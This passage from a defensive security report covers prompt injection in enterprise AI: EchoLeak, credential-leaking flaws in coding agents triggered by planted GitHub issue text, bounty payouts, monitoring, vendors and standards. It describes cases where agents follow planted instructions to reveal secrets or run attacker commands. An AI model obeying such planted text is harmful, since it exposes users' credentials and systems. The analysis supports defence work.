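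Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general category for injection flaws, in which a program fails to neutralise special characters or commands in its input. David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to such flaws. Ravia also finds the existing categories too broad, and hopes that a narrower one for scope violations will lead to a specific defence, as happened after engineers distinguished stack overflows from other buffer overflows.

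Nobody has reported a real victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence of malicious use. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none". These statements are probably not independent, because Microsoft holds the service's logs and the others would have struggled to check them. None of them explains how Microsoft searched for victims.

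Vulnerability tools made for installed software can give misleading results for a service like Copilot. In November 2026, GCVE's entry for EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw, still included an automated estimate of about a 7% chance that attackers would exploit it in the next 30 days, a higher estimate than 94% of scored flaws received. Microsoft had repaired the service 18 months earlier, and customers have no old version to update.

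### Three companies repair their coding agents

Repairs are more complicated when customers run an agent in their own systems. For example, many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue". A project can set up a coding agent to read and respond to each new issue automatically. The agent may have access to secrets, such as keys for other services, while it reads text from strangers.

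Elad Meged of Novee Security found weaknesses in the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Gemini CLI (Google) and Codex (OpenAI), and demonstrated them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged tested each agent on its developer's own repository with the default settings, so the companies could not blame a customer's configuration. In each case, one part of the system labelled something as safe, and a later part, which had more power than the original decision allowed for, relied on that label.

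| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Running an attacker's commands and stealing credentials | Stealing credentials and tampering with software that others use | Carrying planted instructions into a more privileged stage |
| Repair | A series of patches | New rules about what the agent trusts | Separate, isolated stages |
| Public notice | A CVE record | An advisory with a severity of 10.0 | Documentation that treats the instruction file as untrusted |
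| Customer's task | Install version 2.1.163 or later | Install version 0.39.1 or later and review each workflow | Separate the stages of any similar workflow |

Meged found three successive flaws in the GitHub version of Claude Code, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Anthropic released several patches before it assigned a CVE number. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes an overly broad list of pre-approved web addresses. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates the patch to 17 June, and the CVE record appeared six days later. The flaw scores 9.1 (critical) under CVSS 3.1 but 6.0 (medium) under CVSS 4.0.

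Microsoft (2026) also reported that Claude Code's GitHub version could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content. Repeated discoveries of such flaws in one product suggest that narrow patches did not change the underlying design, in which the same agent had access to both secrets and untrusted content. They may also reflect the number of researchers examining a popular product.

Google announced a broader change on 24 April 2026. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it used to trust the settings in a project's folder automatically, even if a stranger had supplied them. It now requires the customer to declare the folder trusted. Google also fixed a mode in which the agent ignored detailed limits on the commands it could run. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

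Google warned that some customers' automated jobs would stop working as a result, and some might fail without an error message. Such disruption is one reason suppliers prefer narrow patches. Customers whose software updated automatically received the new version, but those who had locked the software to a specific version had to change it, and all affected customers had to review their settings.

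OpenAI split its own workflow into isolated jobs, so instructions in a file written at an early stage could no longer reach a later stage with more privileges. This protects OpenAI's repository, but Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable, because an update cannot rearrange a workflow that a customer designed.

Witts reports that all the flaws now have patches. Google's and OpenAI's repairs look more durable than Anthropic's first ones because they removed an assumption instead of closing a single attack route. But no one has published a test comparing the repaired products, and Anthropic has since added further protections.

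### What bounties pay for

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic encourage reports like Meged's by paying bounties to outsiders who find flaws. A bounty's rules define its scope, meaning which products it covers and which effects qualify. Scope matters for prompt injection because almost anyone can make a model say something odd, and a company that paid for every example would receive far more reports than it could use.

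An earlier case shows how three companies applied their rules. In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan, who had worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. Text planted in GitHub discussions caused each tool to reveal credentials. GitHub's tool did so only after a developer assigned it the issue containing the text.

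SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw critical and paid $100. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. According to The Next Web, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens. After confirming it could, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid in November. GitHub at first called the finding a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March 2026.

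All three companies paid for attacks that stole credentials, and Anthropic's question suggests that the severity of the theft mattered more than the model following an outsider's instructions. Someone who reports a flaw in the office assistant's mail service should therefore document which file the attack exposed or which action it caused. The amounts also show that a critical score does not guarantee a large payment. A researcher who expects $100 for months of work may look for flaws elsewhere or publish the flaw without waiting for a repair.

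### Vulnerability or expected limitation

GitHub paid Guan but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. A serious argument supports this view. A conventional vulnerability is a mistake in code, which the supplier can correct before telling customers which version is safe, but no version of a current language model is immune to prompt injection. If every prompt that worked as an attack received a CVE number, the catalogue could fill with flaws that no update would fix.

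The Next Web argues that the consequences are the same as for any other flaw, since a token revealed by a model is as useful to a thief as one revealed by a programming error. Anthropic expanded the security section of its documentation, but none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number for Guan's findings. Scanners therefore could not flag the problem, and customers who stayed on an older version might never have learned they were exposed.

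Both sides are partly right, because an attack like Guan's depends on two weaknesses. The model tends to follow planted instructions, and its developer can reduce this tendency but not remove it. The product also gives the same agent a stranger's text, powerful tools and secret keys, which is a design decision the supplier can change. Guan similarly objects that the agents had these tools and secrets in the environment where they processed untrusted text.

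The CVE record for Claude Code fits this division. It identifies an overly broad list of approved addresses and lists the version that fixes it, but doesn't suggest that the model can no longer be deceived. Google's April advisory similarly describes faulty rules about trust and commands. A sensible policy would be to assign a CVE number whenever a supplier can fix the product around the model, and to describe the model's remaining weakness in documentation that every customer can find.

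Customers can also use this division to judge a repair. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had responded to his report by adding protective instructions to the system prompt but had left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of granting only those that a security review needs. Guan believed that the attack would still work in principle against Anthropic's product with new wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the repair. A customer should ask whether a repair would still hold if the model followed another planted instruction. If it would not, the customer has to remove the secrets or tools itself.

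### Whether monitoring catches real attacks

There is less public evidence about monitoring than about models and detectors. Researchers discovered and reported EchoLeak and the flaws in the coding agents, and none of the published accounts describes a security team noticing one of these attacks in its logs. David C's advice about failed calls is reasonable, but it is based on a prediction about how attackers behave, and no detection rate has been measured for it.

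The Next Web says attackers already exploit vulnerabilities of this kind, but its three GitHub examples are demonstrations by researchers. Its clearest account of real losses is the case of the purchasing agent, where monitoring did not catch the problem until $5 million in orders had gone through. Microsoft says EchoLeak affected no customers. That statement may rest on a thorough search of its logs, which would be an important example of monitoring, but outsiders cannot assess a search that Microsoft has not described.

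Companies may keep monitoring successes private because publishing them would reveal what the security team watches and might alarm customers. They may also consider an attack that a mail server blocked too minor to report. The lack of published successes is therefore poor evidence that monitoring fails, but without them buyers have no basis for assuming that it works.

A company can gather its own evidence by testing its response plans for compromised agents, as Underhill recommends. With a senior manager's permission, it could send harmless test attacks, aimed at dummy files, to a few live assistants over a month without telling the analysts on duty. It would then record how many attacks raised an alert, how long an analyst took to respond, and whether the logs were complete enough to identify the source email.

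Even a small exercise is informative if the company interprets the results cautiously. If analysts notice 14 of 20 test attacks, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. The six missed attacks are more useful than the percentage because each one shows whether the log lacked a record, no rule connected the records, or an analyst saw the alert and closed it. The company can fix each of these problems without waiting for a supplier.

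## Buying protection and checking vendors' claims

A company that lacks the staff to build detectors, attack its own assistant or watch its logs can pay others to do all three. In *The Convergence of AI and Data Security*, Pingree counts well over 100 vendors selling AI security products and finds that most address only a small part of the problem. The company behind the office assistant therefore has to find out what a product covers before checking how well it works.

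### What the products do

Pingree, an analyst at the research firm SACR, divides the market into six groups:

| Type of product | What it could do for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Data security | Locate confidential files and block attempts to send them out |
| Discovery | List the agents that staff use, including any that nobody approved |
| Governance and compliance | Compare the assistant's settings with company policy |
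| Identity control | Track which files and services the assistant uses, and under whose authority |
| Runtime protection | Screen text and block actions while the assistant works |
| Threat detection and response | Alert the security team and help it contain an attack |

Detectors belong to runtime protection. Pingree expects the six groups to merge into single platforms, and ranks 15 vendors on their strategy and their products' features and execution. Neither measure is a detection rate, so a high rank is not evidence that a product catches attacks.

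Many products concentrate on prompts. Bali (2026), in *Prompt Security in Enterprise AI*, explains that such a product can show a security team what a user wanted, whether the request contained confidential data, and whether it broke company policy or looked unusual, but not what the agent did next, which may be dangerous even if the request was ordinary. Bali works for Darktrace, which sells a broader monitoring product and so gains from this argument. But the argument holds for the office assistant, where the employee types a harmless request for a summary and the attack arrives through the mailbox.

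### Large companies buy the specialists

Established security companies have bought many of the specialists, and one model developer has joined them. The companies' own announcements cover most of the details of these five deals:

| Buyer | Specialist | What the specialist offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications | Agreed in April 2025, completed the same year |
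| Check Point | Lakera | A detector and a red-teaming service | Agreed in September 2025, since completed |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | A tool for testing AI applications | Agreed in March 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Protection for coding agents on employees' computers | Completed in April 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | A gateway between applications and models | Completed in 2026 |

Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement to buy Protect AI and confirmed in a later notice that the deal had closed. Palo Alto Networks (2026) presented its purchase of Koi as a response to the spread of coding agents, and it separately announced that it had completed its purchase of Portkey. Check Point (2025) expected to close its purchase of Lakera by the end of that year, and the trade report *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* says that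 it did.

Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* also reports that SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Cato Networks bought Aim and Tenable bought Apex. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 F5 bought CalypsoAI and CrowdStrike bought Pangea.

The purchases are good evidence that large security companies expect demand. These companies already sell to thousands of businesses, and they chose to buy a finished product rather than spend time building one. The terms of the Lakera and Protect AI deals were private. The Lakera price in Ynetnews' headline is an estimate, and Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) repeats a figure of about $500 million for Protect AI.

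Acquisition prices are weak evidence of effectiveness, because a buyer also pays for staff, customers and expected sales. Protect AI published ProtectAI v2, the detector that caught 0.5% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's study at a 1% false-positive rate. Palo Alto Networks may use a better detector in its commercial products, but customers cannot tell from the price the company paid for Protect AI.

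Popularity is no better as evidence. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used their tool and that 130,000 use it each month. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites PitchBook data that valued the company at only $86 million after its July 2025 funding round. The user counts and the valuation don't measure the quality of Promptfoo's tests.

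The Promptfoo deal also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI (2026) plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI "coworkers", while other companies use the same tool to test OpenAI's models. The founders promise to keep Promptfoo open source, so outsiders can inspect its tests. A company choosing between OpenAI and a competitor should still run a second tool.

When another company buys a detector's vendor, existing customers can benefit from a single contract and from alerts that combine the detector's findings with those from mail servers and laptops. But the new owner may also replace the detector, move its data to another country or stop supporting it outside the owner's platform. Any of these changes is a reason to repeat the tests that led to the original choice.

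### How many companies have bought a defence

In December 2025, VentureBeat reported a survey of 100 technical decision-makers at companies ranging from startups to enterprises with more than 10,000 employees. Of the respondents, 34.7% said their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". The other 65.3% said it had not or could not confirm that it had, and most of those without a product had no clear plan to buy one.

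The 34.7% figure is a rough estimate. Some respondents may have skipped the question, since 34.7% of 100 is not a whole number (34 out of 98 would fit). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and VentureBeat does not say how it chose its respondents.

The answers combine "no" with "don't know", so they do not support VentureBeat's conclusion that nearly two-thirds of organisations running AI systems have no dedicated protection. The question was also about purchases, so a company that ran a free detector, gave its assistant read-only access and required approval for every message could truthfully answer no. So could one that followed OpenAI's advice for its browser agent, which includes keeping the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and avoiding broad instructions. A company could also answer yes after buying a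 filter that never screens its assistant's email.

Larger datasets from 2026 measure other things. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses technical data from over 1,200 organisations, so it doesn't rely on respondents knowing what their company runs. It finds that 51.5% use AI to build their own applications, and that 80% of deployments on SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running AI models, keep all five of the main insecure default settings. The second figure is useful evidence of careless cloud configuration, but neither shows how many companies screen tool outputs or limit what their agents can do. Orca also sells cloud security, and the organisations it can observe may differ from the rest.

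Other surveys record opinions. Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge* reports that 76% of organisations consider prompt injection their main AI security concern. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* cites Cisco's finding that 83% of organisations plan to deploy agents and 29% feel ready to do so securely. Worry and confidence are poor measures of protection, since a company that has just tested its assistant may feel less ready than one that never has.

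The published figures can also seem to contradict each other. ENERGENAI, which sells automated threat detection, says that 67% of enterprise teams report having defences against prompt injection, almost twice VentureBeat's figure. Sophos cites a survey in which only 1% of enterprises had a dedicated budget for AI security. These figures could all be true if many teams count the protections built into a model as a defence, and if companies that buy a filter pay for it from their general security budget, but a reader cannot tell without the exact survey questions. The surveys do support the conclusion that far more companies worry about prompt injection than are known to have bought something to deal with it.

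### Where the 73% comes from

Vectra AI also states that prompt injection appears in "over 73%" of the production AI deployments assessed in security audits, and credits OWASP. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* makes almost the same claim and also credits OWASP. Many websites repeat the figure, probably in part because it is alarming, precise and attributed to a respected organization.

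OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry for this risk in the 2025 list, defines the flaw, suggests seven countermeasures and describes nine attack scenarios, but does not contain the figure or any other estimate of how common the flaw is. The figure could be in another OWASP document, but a writer who relies on it should be able to say which one.

A figure for the share of deployments that are vulnerable is unlikely to come from either of OWASP's recent lists. Practitioners decided the 2025 ranking by vote, which doesn't measure that share. OWASP added incident records in 2026, but they leave out applications that had no incident, so they can't be used to calculate it either.

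Other websites credit the 73% figure to different sources. orchestrator-dev's *The Hidden Attack Surface* (2026) credits the security company HiddenLayer and applies the figure to "exploitable vulnerabilities" in general rather than to prompt injection. SoftwareSeni's *Prompt Injection in Production* and AI for Orgs credit Cisco. ENERGENAI credits OWASP's 2026 list, but its article was online by March 2026, five months before OWASP published that list.

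The origin of the number is unknown, but there are two clues. Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* contains a sentence very similar to Vectra AI's, also credited to OWASP, but it gives no percentage and describes prompt injection only as appearing "consistently" across audited deployments. One website may have copied another's wording and altered it. SoftwareSeni places the 73% beside an attack success rate of 73.2% for systems without layered defences. Somebody may have reported that share of attack attempts as a share of companies, but the match could also be a coincidence.

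A reader can check most security statistics by opening the document that supposedly contains the number, which often shows whether the number is there. Comparing publication dates can also expose an impossible citation. If the original exists, the reader still needs to know what was counted and out of how many. For instance, a figure for audited deployments leaves out every company that never ordered an audit, and companies may order one because they already suspect a problem.

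The share depends just as much on what counts as "vulnerable". Contestants in Gray Swan's first large competition successfully attacked every agent, so by that standard the share was 100%. An auditor who tried ten old attacks on each agent would have reported a lower share. A prevalence figure that omits the attackers' skill and number of attempts therefore cannot be compared with any other, and it adds nothing to what the company can learn by testing its own assistant.

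### Six questions for a vendor

David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and advises buyers to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce it. Buyers have to work with claims like those in Check Point's announcement of the Lakera deal. The company promises a detection rate above 98%, fewer than 0.5% false positives and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds, but the announcement does not describe the tests behind these figures.

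**Which inputs does the product screen?** The answer should name emails, attachments, calendar entries, search results and images separately. A product connected only to the chat window would not screen an email from a stranger. The vendor should also explain what happens to files that the product cannot read or that exceed its length limit, because some products may let such files through unscreened.

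**Whose data produced the detection rate?** Check Point mentions more than 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf, Lakera's public game in which players try to trick an AI system. Players' prompts may look very different from instructions inside an invoice or a database record, and Liu found that a detector's rate on one kind of text is a poor guide to its rate on another. The number of attacks in the test also matters. A detector that caught 49 of 50 attacks would have a measured rate of 98%, but its true rate could be as low as 89%.

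**How many false alarms come with that detection rate?** Both rates have to be measured at the same threshold and on the same kind of text. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs a day, ten of them hostile, a product with exactly 98% detection and 0.5% false positives would catch almost all of the attacks and raise about 50 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in six would be real, a much higher share than in the earlier calculation with Prompt Guard 2. At three minutes each, checking the false alarms would still take two and a half hours of staff time a day, which might cost more than the product.

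**What happens when the product fails?** If the screening service is unavailable, the application can either let text through unscreened (failing open) or stop working (failing closed). An application that fails open can lose its protection without anyone noticing, while one that fails closed stops during every vendor outage. As a middle course, the company could let the assistant keep reading and summarising during an outage but prevent it from sending messages.

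A product in this position can also become a way in for attackers. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a malicious version of LiteLLM, a free package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March 2026. A buyer should ask how the vendor checks its own updates and whether customers can delay them.

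**How much delay does screening add to a whole task?** A detector that needs 50 milliseconds per tool output would add about 0.2 seconds to an office task with 3.5 outputs. A language model acting as judge, at 1.5 seconds per output, would add more than five seconds. Vendors may quote an average for short texts, so the buyer should ask how long the slowest 1% of requests take and how long it takes to screen a long contract.

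A cloud detector protecting an email assistant may receive every email the assistant reads. The contract should state where the vendor processes this text, how long the vendor keeps it, which subcontractors can access it and whether the vendor trains its detectors on it. Check Point says Lakera's platform constantly adapts to new threats, so a customer should find out whether its own emails are used for this. These practices can change when a larger company buys the vendor.

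A vendor may have good reason to keep some details of its detector secret, because a full description could help attackers, but it can answer these six questions without giving one. The buyer can check several of the answers by running the product in logging mode on its own recorded tool outputs before signing a long contract.

### What standards ask for

Vendors and their customers often cite standards as evidence of security. David C aligned the NCSC's advice on prompt injection with ETSI's baseline requirements for AI security (technical specification TS 104 223) and grouped the measures into four areas: raising awareness of the risk among developers and the people responsible for it, designing limits that do not depend on the model, making injection harder, and monitoring. Buying a detector helps mainly with making injection harder.

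OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection is similarly broad. Its seven countermeasures are instructions that restrict the model's behaviour, checks on the format of its output, filtering, minimal permissions, human approval for high-risk actions, labels on outside content, and adversarial testing. A detector covers filtering, and a red-teaming service can cover testing. The buyer has to arrange most of the others itself, so a vendor that promises "OWASP coverage" should say which measures it means.

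NIST's taxonomy defines types of attack but doesn't set requirements. NIST has also been developing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Vectra AI expected a public draft during the US government's 2026 fiscal year. A draft can help a company plan, but its requirements may change after a vendor claims to comply with them.

Some claims overstate what existing standards require. Obsidian Security says that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO 42001 now "mandate" specific controls against prompt injection. NIST's framework is voluntary. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate can show that a vendor has a process for assessing risks, but not that its detector catches attacks.

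OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, includes a maturity framework for agents. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition draws on catalogued vulnerabilities, suppliers' advisories and reports of breaches. Maturity frameworks let an organisation compare its practices with a series of levels and decide what to improve next. A high level reflects well-developed practices, but attackers may still succeed against a particular agent.

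### How far compliance counts as evidence

The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can check the result that matters or only the existence of a control. For the office assistant, the difference looks like this:

| Requirement | What an auditor can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | The assistant's login cannot open payroll files | Whether the files it can open will leak |
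| Filtering | A detector screens every tool output | How many attacks it catches |
| Human approval | No external message leaves without a click | Whether employees read the message first |
| Adversarial testing | Testers attacked the assistant and developers repaired the faults | Whether more skilled attackers would succeed |
| Monitoring | The log contains every tool call | Whether anyone would notice an attack |

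Compliance is most reliable as evidence for fixed limits. If the file server refuses the assistant's login, an auditor can confirm this by trying the login, and the result will hold until somebody changes the permissions. Compliance is least reliable as evidence for detectors and resistant models, which can be present, documented and switched on but still fail against many attacks.

Standards are still useful to a buyer. They stop a company from overlooking areas such as logging and give it terms to put in a contract. They also make it harder for a manager to treat a purchased filter as a complete defence. Before relying on a certificate or report, the company should check who carried out the assessment, when, and on which version of which product. A vendor's own assessment of an older detector is weak evidence of how well the current one works.
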